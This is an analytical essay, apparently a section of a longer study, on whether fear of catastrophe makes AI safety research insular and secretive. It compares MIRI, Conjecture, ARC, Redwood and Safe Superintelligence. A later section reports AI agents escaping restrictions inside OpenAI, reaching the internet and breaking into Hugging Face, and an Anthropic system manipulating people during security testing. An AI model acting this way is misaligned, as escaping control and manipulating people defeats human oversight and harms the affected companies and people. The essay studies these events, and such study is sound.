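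Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) covers blog posts and preprints as well as conference papers. It sorts a year's work into about 70 agendas and links to about 800 items, up from about 200 in 2023 and 300 in 2024. The increase is weak evidence that the field has broadened, because the reviewers say on the page *Methodology* that it reflects a more thorough search each year as well as a bigger field. They also redraw their categories every year and say they mostly capture work on problems that someone can already write a paper about. One group complained that a language model appeared to have invented the titles the review gave for the group's three listed outputs.

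The agendas vary widely in size. Arb Research estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on iterative alignment, which means nudging existing models toward better behavior through further training, and that 10 to 50 work on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model. The review's page *Orthodox Problems* (2025) also matches agendas with the basic problems they might help solve if they succeeded. It lists 24 agendas for the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six for the tendency of a goal-directed system to resist being shut down or changed. The 70 agendas in the review therefore don't necessarily cover the dangers evenly.

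Counts of people are even rougher. One estimate from September 2025 put the field at about 600 full-time technical researchers and 500 people in policy, governance and advocacy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. It relied on the websites of organizations that specialize in AI safety, and it missed many academics and Chinese groups. Its largest technical category was "miscellaneous", so it doesn't show how evenly people were spread across topics. The estimate suggests that nontechnical work grew faster than technical work, which would make the field broader.

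The popular topics in AI safety research have changed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the academic literature, found growth in publications since 2016 and a large body of work on safe reinforcement learning, in which a system must avoid dangerous actions while it learns by trial and error. Attention has since moved to language models. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model, reached 100 papers in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). That was 3.7 times its earlier level, with no corresponding decline in any similar topic.

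So published research has probably not crowded into fewer agendas. But most of it now assumes that dangerous AI will resemble today's models closely enough for experiments on those models to be informative. Counting everything in Silva's table except agent foundations as a single bet on that assumption gives an effective number of 1.03. This grouping exaggerates, since research on policy or on supervising AI might remain useful if the technology changed. But MIRI's leaders saw the field in roughly this way when they complained that most other researchers were avoiding the central difficulties.

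The effective number also doesn't measure what counts as evidence or whose problems researchers study, which were Silva's main concerns. About 94 percent of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and about 1 percent studied people. Only 11 percent of the abstracts mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 percent in AI ethics, and no safety paper named Black communities. The definition of safety put most work on social bias under ethics, which explains part of this gap. Silva therefore also checked how papers on race described racial harm, regardless of the field the models had assigned them to, and found that only three of 254 described it as a safety problem.

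Only 28 papers, or 1.3 percent, covered control, deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which are among the dangers people in AI safety most often cite to explain why the field exists. Either researchers publish this work elsewhere, or they talk about catastrophe much more than they study it directly.

### How closed is the field?

A field can pursue many agendas and still be closed if the people pursuing them all know one another and share the same assumptions. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made this complaint in an article about researchers and funders who live and work in a few buildings in Berkeley, San Francisco and London, and who often date, hire and fund people from the same circle. Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also a leading funder of the field, so the publication had little to gain by making the criticism.

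The article quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, on three reasons that researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in academic venues. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. The first reason is a clear example of insularity. The second is to be expected from people new to research, and the third could come from fear of imminent AGI or from an ordinary heavy workload.

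The drawbacks are already visible in mechanistic interpretability. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers to the field ignored mainstream conferences and so rediscovered existing methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. Another group of researchers compared studies of scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with experiments in the 1970s on teaching language to apes. They argued that in both cases a close-knit group was too quick to see what it hoped or feared to find.

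Prominent experts in the field have said similar things. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a survey from about two years earlier that asked 17 of them what mistakes the AI safety community was making. The most common answers were excessive theorizing and "being too insular." The article argues that the insularity was partly deliberate. People in AI safety preferred quiet conversations with policymakers because they worried that publicity would set off a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to worry, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

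The commentator Anton Leicht doubts that a broader movement is the cure. He told Transformer that a popular campaign might drop its focus on extinction risk in favor of causes that attract crowds, such as opposition to data centers. He thinks the field's best assets are its credibility as a source of expertise and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy movement could lose both. His argument concerns politics, however, and a group can control its public message while still inviting skeptical scientists to examine its research.

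Some critics blame a shared worldview more than the fact that researchers live near one another. One person who had spent several years around AI safety argued that people in the field with links to effective altruism put AGI at the center of everything. They see rising AI test scores as frightening evidence, but the scores mean very little to someone who doubts that such tests predict real-world power. The critic explained this mostly by selection, as Schneider's model of organizations does, and added that people who share the worldview come to award the grants. The critic admitted that this was an impression, not a study. Someone who had attended a recent conference on safe and ethical AI replied that the people there were much less certain, and also worried about war, inequality and climate change.

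Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues reached a related conclusion in a 2023 study of the field's culture. As Silva summarizes it, they called AI safety an epistemic community, meaning a network of people who share convictions, methods and standards of knowledge. They thought overlapping sources of funding and a shared commitment to preventing catastrophe held it together. Many scientific specialties would fit most of this description, but the moral commitment is unusual. It may make an idea harder to give up, because the idea is also a person's reason for working in the field.

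The LessWrong post *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* comes closest to claiming that fear itself restricts thinking. It describes a safety researcher who was fairly sure that alignment would be easy. When he told people this, they asked whether he was more than 99 percent sure, and whether he shouldn't keep working for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The post accepts that a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is enormous, but argues that people should still notice when their top priority has become perhaps a hundred times less important. It raises the concern that a mood of urgency was keeping them from noticing.

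If this exchange is typical, the community readily rebuts any good news, which is close to what Staw and colleagues meant by restriction of information. But this is one anecdote, and the researcher's listeners may simply have disagreed with him. One commenter replied that his optimism was a minority opinion and that nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be.

### Two communities that keep to themselves

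*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to measure the separation between the two fields. It maps who wrote with whom across 6,442 papers on AI safety and AI ethics from twelve conferences. Overall, 83 percent of collaborations were between authors in the same category. The figure was 73.5 percent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 percent for ethics researchers alone.

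The last two figures are similar, and that matters more for threat rigidity than the size of the first. Researchers in AI ethics mostly study discrimination, privacy and other present harms, and few are motivated by fear of extinction. Yet they kept to their own community almost as much as safety researchers did. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 100 best-connected authors from the network, the ethics figure rose to 75.9 percent, slightly above the 74.4 percent for safety. Evidently, different training, conferences and sources of funding can produce this kind of separation without fear of catastrophe.

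Roytburg and Miller also emphasized how few people connect safety and ethics research, though most of this dependence on a few people comes from how researchers collaborate in general, and only a little from the split between the fields. The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58 percent of the shortest paths between the two fields, and the figure was still 53 percent when the "safety" and "ethics" labels were shuffled at random among the authors. A clearer sign of the split is that only 16.9 percent of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels.

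Their study is weaker evidence about the circle that Transformer described, because Roytburg and Miller used a broad definition of safety that includes making ordinary software robust and explaining its decisions. Silva checked 1,882 of their safety papers against the narrower definition, and only 27 percent qualified. Most of their "safety researchers" may therefore be machine learning specialists who have never posted on LessWrong. Co-authorship data also don't show whom people read, and someone can learn a great deal from a rival without writing a paper with them.

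### Disagreement and new arrivals

People who defend the field point to how much its members disagree, and it would be hard to name a strategy that all of them accept. Hendrycks's attack on interpretability is one example, and Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. Arb Research lists published criticisms beside many of the agendas it describes. Members also disagree about whether alignment is nearly solved or nearly hopeless, and about whether technical work, regulation or public protest offers the best chance of success.

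This is a good answer to the charge that everyone in AI safety thinks alike, but only a partial answer to the charge of insularity. People in a field can disagree strongly with each other without hearing from anyone who doubts their shared assumptions. Without outsiders, there is often nobody to ask whether the field's basic picture of AI is right, and people who have built careers on that picture are unlikely to press the question.

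A stronger reply is that academics also do safety research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compared research on generative AI from universities and AI companies between January 2020 and March 2025. It counted 438 papers on safety and reliability from the universities and 255 from the companies, which concentrated on testing and alignment. Krueger said that until quite recently most academics had dismissed alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, says it is now extremely popular among students. Applications to the MATS training program have grown about twentyfold in three years.

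More people do not automatically bring more ideas. MATS is now almost as hard to get into as Harvard, and the mentors who choose among applicants may prefer those who already share their judgment. Saphra and a co-author observed that some academics had moved into mechanistic interpretability because students wanted supervisors and funders wanted people to fund. Such newcomers strengthen whatever is already popular, but they also bring habits from outside the field, such as checking what earlier researchers have done.

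### How a young field becomes closed

The field's youth could explain its narrowing without any role for fear. In a mature science, researchers agree on methods and on what counts as success, so an outsider can prove that a result is good. Researchers in a young field lack that agreement and rely on research taste, which people acquire by working together and can't easily write down. They hire people whose judgment they already trust and struggle to persuade anyone else, as MIRI struggled to persuade Open Philanthropy's advisers when they reviewed its papers. They also imitate the few projects that seem to have worked, because they have no better guide.

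This account explains some of the insularity that critics dislike. Alex Altair, who had recently chosen members for a new research team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he knew, because he had to vet a stranger from scratch. An employer in an older field can vet strangers partly by their degrees, references and publications. Altair's preference for people he knew saved him time and reduced his risk of a bad choice, though it looks like insularity from outside.

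There is also some evidence that the field lacks common standards. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* reports on a pilot sample of ten papers, checked for worst-case testing, in which researchers try to make a method fail. All of the papers on red-teaming and robustness included it, and none of those on human feedback or mechanistic interpretability did. With ten papers and one coder, this is only a hint, but it suggests that worst-case testing is a habit of particular groups and not yet a standard across the field.

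Even the field's boundary is in dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that AI safety should include any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. Many safety researchers would probably accept that definition, but in practice people often treat work on some harms as marginal or as part of another field. The founders of a young field may draw its boundary around whatever they happen to care about, and later researchers then inherit that boundary.

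A growing field can stay inexperienced for a long time. This may be true of AI safety, even though MIRI turned to alignment around 2003 and more than 20 years is long enough to develop methods. *Methodology* estimates that technical AI safety is growing by about 20 percent a year. At that rate, if nobody ever left, 52 percent of researchers (1 − 1/1.2⁴) would have less than four years in the field. Departures would raise that share further. The methods may be young too, since many of those in Silva's table apply to language models that did not exist a decade ago.

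Youth is a less convincing explanation for a narrow field than for narrow organizations. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that before a science has shared examples to follow, rival schools each begin from their own foundations. Each school may be closed, but together they pursue many different ideas. Research narrows later, once most scientists accept the same starting point. On Kuhn's account, the shift toward experiments on language models would be a sign that AI safety is maturing, because the field now has objects that everyone can study and benchmarks on which strangers can compare results.

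Kuhn's scientists, however, narrowed their work after an approach had proved itself. AI safety may have taken on the focus of a mature science before reaching that point. Language models became the standard object of study because companies built them and they were powerful, not because anyone had shown that aligning them would solve the problem MIRI was worried about.

If the field's youth explains its insularity, the insularity should have been there from the beginning and should ease as methods improve, whereas if fear is the cause, it should get worse when people expect AGI sooner. The growth of academic research fits the first pattern. But several people told the publication Transformer that haste keeps researchers away from universities and journals. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, said that someone expecting AGI within two years may feel there is no time for writing.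 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, complained that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper.

Haste has not made the field as a whole secretive, though. Researchers who skip conferences usually post their results online, where anyone can read them the same day. They lose the scrutiny of reviewers they didn't choose, but they share their work faster, and often with more people, whereas threat rigidity would predict less communication.

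### Faraday, Maxwell and unfinished ideas

Soares gave MIRI's version of the immaturity account when he compared the organization's ideas to Faraday's laboratory notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell turned the discoveries into equations. If he was right, outsiders in 2018 were missing little, and MIRI's difficulty in explaining itself was a normal stage in developing a mature theory.

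History partly supports him. Faraday knew little mathematics and explained electricity and magnetism with "lines of force" that spread through space. George Airy, Britain's Astronomer Royal, dismissed these as vague. Faraday's notebooks were not published until the 1930s, long after physicists had learned everything important in them. MIRI's work on logical induction also won over an outside expert once it was complete.

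However, Faraday published his discoveries from 1831 in a long series of papers, *Experimental Researches in Electricity*, and demonstrated many of them in public lectures. Maxwell wrote that he had decided to read no mathematics on the subject until he had read those papers through. Most scientists could have waited for Maxwell's equations, but Maxwell couldn't have written them if Faraday had released his findings only when he saw a specific benefit. Faraday also couldn't have picked Maxwell out in advance as someone to tell in confidence, because Maxwell was born in the year the series began.

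The analogy therefore supports publishing rough ideas for the rare reader who can finish them. It could still justify MIRI's decision not to spend months polishing explanations for everyone else. Posting rough notes, as Donald Hobson suggested in 2018, would have fit Faraday's example better than nondisclosure did.

Faraday could also point to effects that did not depend on his taste. Anyone who doubted that a moving magnet produces a current in a coil of wire could test it with a magnet and some wire. He had this evidence before his theory was finished, while MIRI in 2018 had mainly abstract arguments. Outsiders can hardly tell a private notebook full of early insights from one full of mistakes, and we remember Faraday's because his ideas worked.

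### Can secrecy keep more ideas alive?

The philosopher Kevin Zollman found that closed groups, which so far have looked like an unavoidable drawback of a young field, can sometimes help. In computer simulations he published in 2007 and 2010, each scientist chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be slightly better or worse. Each uses whichever method seems better, shares the results with certain colleagues and then revises their opinion. In some simulations every scientist sees all the results, and in others the scientists form a ring in which each sees only their own results and those of two neighbors.

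The fully connected groups agreed sooner but settled on the worse method more often. A few unlucky results could persuade everyone to abandon the new method at once, and then nobody produced the evidence that would have shown it was better. In the ring, poor results spread slowly, so someone was usually still using the new method when better results arrived.

Zollman's example was stomach ulcers. In 1954, a doctor named Palmer examined tissue from more than a thousand patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. Most researchers then dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s and proved it largely right. If Palmer's study had reached fewer people, someone might have continued the search.

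A simplified calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that a new method works 55 percent of the time and the old one 50 percent, and that five groups each try the new method ten times. A group abandons the new method if it works fewer than five times, which happens about 26 percent of the time. If the groups don't communicate, the chance that all five abandon it is 0.26⁵, or about 0.1 percent. If they pool their 50 trials and all abandon it when fewer than half succeed, the chance is about 20 percent. Pooling makes each group's judgment somewhat more accurate, but when the pooled results are misleading, all five groups abandon the better method.

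If each group runs 100 trials instead of ten, the chance that the pooled results mislead everyone falls to about 1 percent, so keeping the groups separate adds little protection. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found something similar in 2017 when they tested Zollman's model under a wider range of conditions. Sharing less improved accuracy only when the problem was hard, with few scientists, little data and a small difference between the methods. In easier cases, scientists who shared everything learned faster and were just as likely to be right.

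Alignment research seems to meet these narrow conditions better than most sciences. It has had few researchers and weak evidence, and nobody can easily tell a slightly better approach from a slightly worse one. A field whose members all read the same forum and work in the same few buildings resembles Zollman's fully connected group. By this reasoning, an institute that worked in isolation for a few years might preserve an idea that the rest of the field would abandon too early. MIRI's search for an alternative to gradient descent may have been such an idea, so its secrecy could have widened the field even though it deprived MIRI of criticism.

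The model fits MIRI's policy imperfectly, though. In Zollman's ring, scientists are protected from discouraging news because they don't hear it. MIRI withheld its own results, but its researchers could still read everyone else's. The policy therefore did more to keep MIRI from swaying other groups than to keep them from swaying MIRI. MIRI stayed on an unpopular path because its leaders were confident that the popular ones would fail.

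Zollman showed that this kind of stubbornness can also preserve variety, because scientists with strong initial beliefs keep testing an idea after others have lost faith in it. But when he combined stubbornness with limited communication, the groups did worse because they held on to bad ideas for too long. MIRI had both but still gave up the 2017 program when the results disappointed its leaders.

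The benefit of variety in these simulations also depends on the groups eventually learning from one another. Variety helps because it lasts long enough for good evidence to accumulate, after which the groups come to agree. MIRI has kept the details of its 2017 program private, so another group that wants to replace gradient descent may have to repeat the attempt, and readers who could have seen how to fix it haven't had the details they needed.

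## Do other organizations that fear the same catastrophe behave the same way?

If fear of catastrophe were enough to make an organization secretive and narrow, other organizations with MIRI's fear should resemble it. The closest match is Conjecture, a London company that Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded in late 2021. According to Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, AI that transforms society may arrive within a decade, and nobody knows how to ensure it will be safe. Unlike MIRI, Conjecture was a business, and it raised about $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors.

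### Conjecture's rules

MIRI announced its default of nondisclosure in 2018 without saying who would decide on exceptions. Conjecture's *Information Hazard Policy* (2022) set out such details at length. It assigned every project to one of three levels:

- Secret. Only people on a written list could know about the project. The list could include outsiders.
- Private. Certain groups could know, such as everyone at Conjecture, or Conjecture and one other laboratory.
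- Public. Anyone could know, although staff were still supposed to use discretion.

Employees could ask to make any new project secret, and Leahy, as "infohazard coordinator", had to agree unless he could give a good reason to refuse. Making a project less secret was harder. A secret project became private only if Leahy and everyone working on it agreed. A private project became public only if all its members and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agreed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders and named Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as possibilities.

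The company used a calculation to justify dividing up its secrets. If each of 30 employees has a 95 percent chance of keeping all of them, and their lapses are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent. For a project of five people, it is 77 percent. But requiring everyone's consent to a release lets the most pessimistic member block a useful publication, as at MIRI's closed retreats.

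Conjecture handled secrecy between colleagues better than MIRI did, if Jessica Taylor remembered MIRI's rule correctly. Conjecture employees could say they had a secret project, but nothing more about it. They could also tell outsiders that the company had secret projects even if they worked on none themselves, so saying this did not reveal who knew the secrets.

The policy was also fairly selective. It covered only information that might speed up the arrival of AGI and expressly excluded merely embarrassing information. Conjecture even wanted to hide its interest in some published techniques, because that interest might draw attention to them. In practice, though, Conjecture kept whole projects secret instead of individual findings, and it accepted that this would hide more than necessary. Harmless results could therefore stay private because sorting them was too much trouble.

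Leahy had access to every secret, could veto adding someone to a project, and decided whether a leak was deliberate and therefore punished by dismissal. This is clear constriction of control, but threat rigidity theory predicts that control will tighten after a threat appears. Conjecture's founders were alarmed from the start, so the company has no calmer period to compare with 2022.

Conjecture also wrote that it should generally avoid employing people who had difficulty keeping secrets, which could have made its staff more alike even if no one intended it. Most of its employees relied on coworkers for their social lives, and the company expected that being unable to discuss their work would distress some of them. It considered adding a trusted friend to a secret project for emotional support.

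Conjecture published the policy so that outsiders could hold it to its promises, organizations with similar rules could share sensitive work more confidently, and others could improve the rules. Four months later, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022), in *Conjecture*, reported that many people had praised the policy but that no other organization had publicly adopted one like it, and they knew of only one that had done so privately. Sharing Conjecture's fear was evidently not enough to make other groups copy its rules.

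### Haste led Conjecture to publish faster

Nate Soares had argued that MIRI was in too much of a hurry to explain its research. Conjecture's leaders were in a hurry too, but they decided to publish sooner. In their November 2022 retrospective, they wrote that alignment research had to advance much faster than ordinary science and that most of their own work had made no meaningful progress. They blamed some of the delay on polishing results to impress funders and avoid embarrassment. They planned to share "imperfect, sometimes even stupid" work so that critics could correct it, but to keep hazardous results secret.

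They also narrowed their research. Leahy and colleagues said they would have preferred a broader approach and still believed the field needed many different bets, but with limited funding they chose to concentrate on one unifying agenda. A shortage of money should produce roughly this combination of a narrower agenda and more publicity. The evidence is unusually direct because the leaders themselves named funding as the reason.

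The new agenda was cognitive emulation, building AI from parts that reason in humanlike ways and whose abilities people can predict and limit. Conjecture had previously worked mostly on interpreting existing models, so it was not falling back on its best-learned routine. It withheld most of the technical details from its proposal, *Cognitive Emulation*, because other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI possible. It had outsiders review the proposal before publication, as its policy required.

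Commenters on Conjecture's proposal disagreed about the change. One thought a small company should produce results other researchers could use, such as Conjecture's earlier interpretability work, and that the new plan was worthless unless it succeeded spectacularly. Another welcomed an approach so different from everyone else's. Several asked for a concrete research path or an example of an experiment, but Conjecture had not answered them by June 2023.

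That month, anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They thought its secrecy gave Leahy too much power, since he alone could see all the work and his staff might not know enough to challenge the strategy. They also doubted the policy would survive commercial pressure, because the owners could overturn it. They advised the company to show its new plan to a few trusted researchers if it could not publish the details. Yet they complained that it published too readily, that its evidence was weak and selectively chosen, and that it had no peer-reviewed papers.

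Conjecture's executives called the assessment "a hit piece". They said that much of it concerned plans they had abandoned, and that they could not rebut accusations from unnamed sources. They had discussed their strategy with about 15 grantmakers, and considered this a deeper audit than almost any other AI safety organization had undergone. They also offered to debate anyone publicly. The critics softened their tone but kept their main conclusions.

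The two complaints about publication are compatible. Conjecture released rough work on existing models while withholding details of a plan for building a different kind of AI, which is what a company worried about information hazards would do. But outsiders could not check whether the hidden details were dangerous or merely unfinished.

### Equally worried groups that publish

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Christiano founded in 2021, is a useful comparison because its theoretical research is about as ambitious as MIRI's. ARC aims to develop a backup plan for alignment in case today's methods fail completely. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

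ARC nevertheless published its central problem early on, how to get an AI system to report what it knows, and offered outsiders prizes for promising solutions. In 2023 its theory team had only three members. A group can therefore be very worried, tiny and committed to one line of research without being secretive.

Redwood Research, which studies how to prevent harm even from AI systems that are trying to cause it, is a closer comparison for Conjecture. In 2023, Conjecture's critics judged that the two had similar budgets and staff numbers, and that both had mainly hired people without machine learning research experience. Redwood published much of its main work as technical papers. It focused first on training models to resist failures, then on interpretability, and later on controlling untrustworthy models.

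Safe Superintelligence resembles MIRI more in how little it discloses. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They called building safe superintelligence the most important technical problem of our time and promised it would be their only goal and product. The company appears to have released no technical research in its first year. But it was also competing with other companies to develop more powerful AI, and investors gave it $1 billion within about three months of its founding. Any result that was dangerous to publish would probably also be a valuable trade secret, so we can infer little about the founders' fears from the company's silence.

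| Organization | Stated concern | Publication | Hiring | Research bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjecture, 2022–23 | Transformative AI within a decade, with no known way to make it safe | Public, private and secret projects | Rapid growth, largely from the effective altruism movement | Several, then one |
| ARC | About even odds of takeover if AI is built as fast as possible | Publishes its main ideas | Three theorists in 2023 | One |
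| Redwood Research | AI systems may try to defeat their developers' controls | Publishes papers and informal posts | Mostly newcomers to machine learning research in its early years | A few, mostly in succession |
| Safe Superintelligence, 2024–25 | Safety must stay ahead of growing capabilities | Almost nothing technical | A small, handpicked team | One |

All four organizations concentrated their efforts, as small groups often do, but they differed greatly in how much they published. Their secrecy seems to depend more on the type of research than on how much they feared catastrophe. MIRI's 2017 program, cognitive emulation and Safe Superintelligence's work all aimed to build AI in new or more powerful ways, whereas ARC and Redwood mostly studied how people could understand or supervise it. Anyone worried about hazards would guard research on building AI more closely.

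One weakness of this comparison is that MIRI may have been more secretive partly because it was more afraid. Christiano's estimate is alarming but well short of the near certainty that Yudkowsky expressed. Another weakness is that the groups share donors and advisers. Christiano, for example, gave feedback on Conjecture's policy while leading an organization that did not publicly adopt a similar one.

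### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026

The summer of 2026 offers a test with a more immediate threat. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, began escaping their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and reached the internet. In July, agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face published its own account that month, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its agents' role at the end of July.

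In August, METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an investigation of the attack. Yudkowsky and colleagues say that its findings were much worse than the first announcements had implied. Britain's AI Security Institute published a report on a similar incident, in which an Anthropic system manipulated people during cybersecurity testing. Anthropic had already disclosed in the spring that its Mythos model had hacking abilities comparable to a nation-state's, and had started a project to head off the resulting security crisis.

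OpenAI also announced in August that it could no longer rule out that one of its models had "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating in its safety framework. Soon afterward, the *Financial Times* reported that the company had dismantled the team that assessed such dangers, according to *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI* (Bilge and Miotti, 2026). Bilge and Miotti, who work for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, saw this as evidence that nobody was prepared. It might also look like constriction of control, but only if the assessments passed to fewer or more senior people, and dissolving the team does not establish that because the company could have given the work to others.

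These disclosures are weak evidence of how an alarmed research institute would behave without outside pressure. OpenAI faced a victim that was already talking, and customers, regulators and journalists who were demanding an explanation. AI companies can also be candid about an accident while keeping their training methods secret from competitors. The episode does show why an organization's own account of its secrets needs independent checking, since the public would have had a milder account of what happened without METR's investigation.

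There was open dissent among OpenAI's overseers as well. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs OpenAI's safety practices. Speaking only for himself, he said publicly that the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover, and that developers should probably slow down now. This dissent is compatible with threat rigidity theory. Although the theory is best known for predicting that groups close ranks, Staw and colleagues expected more dissent when members trace a threat to their own group's failings, and OpenAI's agents had caused this one.

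### Do policy groups keep quiet to seem respectable?

Two of Conjecture's founders have since become associated with a public campaign by ControlAI. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026 and is now ControlAI's US director, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. Alfour devised ControlAI's plan for telling lawmakers directly that superintelligence could cause human extinction. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a ban on developing it. This is consistent with Conjecture's old policy, which restricted technical information but not warnings. But it weakens the case that fear of extinction generally makes people reticent.

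In *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community* (February 2026), Alfour blamed much of the field's reticence on a wish to seem respectable. He argued that most politicians had never heard of the danger, while AI policy groups assumed that politicians would reject it as too extreme. Experts had warned ControlAI that politicians would not consider extinction risk or binding regulation. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers anyway, and 112 supported its campaign in little more than a year.

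Alfour divided this work into four steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them and getting them to act. In his experience, persuasion was the easiest because people do not want to die. He described the "Spectre" as an unplanned pattern in which social unease, admiration for clever strategies and close ties to AI companies kept producing respectable alternatives to plain speech. Examples were testing models, working on a company's safety team and campaigning about a less frightening problem. He counted ControlAI's own earlier campaign against deepfakes (convincing fake images or recordings of real people) among these alternatives.

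In the sharpest reply, a commenter questioned his evidence, counting only 35 members of the House of Commons among the 112 supporters, or about 5 percent of its 650 members. The others sat in the House of Lords or in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. That same month, 33 members of the Commons had supported a motion about the dangers of chatbots. The commenter also searched for recent statements by five of the 35 and found only one who had spoken about superintelligence. That member had relied heavily on experiments by Apollo Research, the kind of testing organization that Alfour criticized.

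Alfour answered that his post was meant to show that experts had been wrong to say politicians would not listen, not to report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He pointed to two debates in the House of Lords that January. His figures support this limited claim, but they do not show that campaigning works better than testing models or improving regulation, because signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that would stop companies from making money. They also do not show that everyone who chose other work was avoiding the subject. One commenter, for example, found the case for catastrophe convincing but hesitated to support a ban because enforcing it might require intrusive government control of computers.

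Other people had practical reasons for caution. After a violent attack that people in AI safety condemned, Transformer suggested that such violence might be a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn anger into political action. Its criticism that the field alarmed people without giving them enough to do is nearly the reverse of Alfour's complaint.

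A desire for respectability could explain why a think tank avoids the word "extinction", but not why MIRI or Conjecture withheld research, since both discussed extinction openly. The organizations Alfour criticizes often published technical results but said little about extinction to politicians. Their silence might still come from fear of a milder threat, because a policy group that sounds extreme could lose its access to officials and then its donors. To count as threat rigidity, though, that fear would also have to narrow what their staff considered or concentrate decisions among their leaders, and Alfour offers little evidence of either.

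His explanation can be tested as the subject becomes more respectable. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, publicly warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, and that Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a ban on it. If fear of sounding extreme held policy groups back, they should now speak more plainly, even if their estimates of the danger stay the same.
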